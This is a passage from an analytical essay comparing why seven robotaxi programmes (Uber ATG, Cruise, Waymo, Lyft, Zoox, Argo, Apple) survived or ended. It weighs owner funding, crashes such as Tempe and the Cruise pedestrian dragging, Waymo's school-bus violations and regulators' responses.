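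GM could have afforded to keep funding Cruise. GM (2025) reported an adjusted profit of $14.9 billion for 2024, after deducting Cruise's loss, and its board had approved $6 billion of share buybacks in June 2024. Richard Bishop, a robotaxi industry consultant, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet but that a profit was "way out there with a lot of uncertainty". Ford had said much the same about Argo, although Argo had not had an accident like the one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

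Still, Cruise supports the culture explanation better than ATG does. Its cars were already carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel when the DMV suspended its permits. Cruise then spent 14 months off the market while Waymo expanded, so its conduct helped create the competition that GM complained about. A more candid Cruise might well have kept its permits and perhaps GM's support. ATG also lost time after its crash, but it had no driverless cars to take off the road.

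After the Tempe crash, Uber got permission to test again in both Pennsylvania and California, and it raised $1 billion from outside investors within 13 months of the crash. Cruise never resumed carrying passengers without a driver. Mathews wrote that Uber never regained trust after Tempe, which makes the two cases seem more alike than they were.

### Why Waymo kept going

Waymo had a long head start and an owner that could wait for results. Google began the project in 2009 and, according to evidence in the Uber lawsuit, had spent about $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015, less than half of what ATG spent in under six years before Uber gave it up. Google's project took more than eight years to start running cars regularly on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and it did not have to show a profit during that time.

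Waymo first raised outside money in 2020, in a round of $2.25 billion. It raised another $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in each round. The four rounds total more than ten times what ATG spent. Alphabet can bear losses from self-driving cars more easily than GM could. In 2024 its group of experimental businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $4.4 billion, about 4 per cent of Alphabet's operating profit of $112 billion. Cruise's loss that year equalled 11 per cent of GM's adjusted profit.

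In about 2013 Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, let employees use cars that drove themselves on motorways, on condition that they watched the road. Cameras in the cars filmed them looking at their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. Google concluded that it could not rely on people as a backup and decided to build only cars that needed no driver. About four years later, ATG cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one.

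Waymo continued to use people to supervise its test cars, and in June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, one of them fell asleep while alone in a car on a California motorway. The Information reported in October that the driver had switched off the automated system by touching the accelerator, and that the car had hit the central barrier. Nobody else was hurt. Waymo then put a second person in its cars at night. The two companies' operators failed in much the same way, and the difference in outcomes was partly luck.

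Waymo moved cautiously in San Francisco while Cruise tried to expand across the country as fast as it could, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025). However, Waymo has not always been open. In 2022 it went to court to stop the California DMV from releasing parts of its permit application that it regarded as trade secrets.

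### Waymo's scale, incidents and safety record

By September 2026, Waymo was offering driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. The next month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

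State data for September show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week. But *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) noted that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Waymo has shown that robotaxis can work and that people will ride in them, but not yet that they make money. Ford, GM and Uber all doubted that robotaxis would become profitable soon enough.

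Waymo has had trouble with regulators too. Its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then drove past. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into the vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reported that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

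Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a repair, and most people treat this as a software fault. If ATG's cars had done the same, critics would probably have blamed Uber's culture.

Waymo's overall record is much better than ATG's was. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. That is too few miles to judge much about deaths, since American traffic kills about one person every 80 million miles.

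By the same measure, if ATG's cars had been as safe as ordinary traffic, there would have been roughly a 4 per cent chance of a death in their three million miles. One death is weak evidence, but it suggests that ATG's tests were more dangerous than normal driving and not just unlucky.

### The seven cases side by side

| Company | Owner's ability to fund losses | Serious incident | Regulators' response | Outcome |
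|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber (ATG) | Weak: operating loss of $4.9 billion in 2020 | Test car killed a pedestrian, 2018 | Arizona suspended testing | Handed to Aurora, agreed 2020 |
| Lyft (Level 5) | Weak: net loss of $1.8 billion in 2020 | None comparable | None | Sold to Toyota's Woven Planet, 2021 |
| Zoox | Weak until Amazon bought it | None comparable | None | Still operating under Amazon |
| Argo AI | Strong: Ford and Volkswagen | None comparable | None | Closed, 2022 |
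| Apple | Very strong: profit of $97 billion in 2023 | None comparable | None | Closed, 2024 |
| Cruise | Strong: GM's adjusted profit was $14.9 billion in 2024 | Car dragged an injured pedestrian, 2023 | California suspended driverless permits; fines | Robotaxis ended, 2024 |
| Waymo | Very strong: Alphabet | Cars passed stopped school buses; one hit a child | Federal inquiries, one still open on school buses | Operating in 14 cities |

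Five of the seven programmes ended or lost their owner's support. Three of those five had no serious accident or scandal, so a bad culture is not necessary to explain why a company gave up. A lack of money alone does not explain it either, because Apple, Ford, Volkswagen and GM could all have kept funding their programmes. The owners that quit all decided that the profits were too far away. Khosrowshahi's account of ATG fits this pattern, and Lyft's sale fits it best.

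The table does not rule out that culture made things worse. Uber and Cruise, the two companies whose cars seriously injured someone, both ended their programmes, but this could easily be chance. Five of the seven companies ended theirs, so if accidents had no effect on survival, the chance that Uber and Cruise would both be among the five is 5/7 × 4/6, or about 48 per cent. Seven cases could hardly settle the matter. Even if Uber and Cruise had been the only two to end their programmes, the chance of that happening by luck would have been about 5 per cent.

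The cases also differ in ways that a table does not show. Uber and Cruise drove millions of miles in busy places, while Lyft and Apple drove far less, so a clean record partly reflects how little a company tested. Uber, Zoox and Lyft all made their decisions during the pandemic or its aftermath. Apple and the carmakers never had a ride network to protect, so robotaxis mattered less to them than to Uber. The stated reasons for these decisions come mostly from executives addressing investors, who would rather hear about financial discipline than a loss of trust.

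Waymo is the hardest case to interpret because it had several advantages at once. It started first, had the richest of the patient owners, learned early that people supervising a self-driving car stop watching the road, and had no accident like the one in Tempe. Any one of these might explain its survival, and no other company had all but one of them to serve as a comparison.
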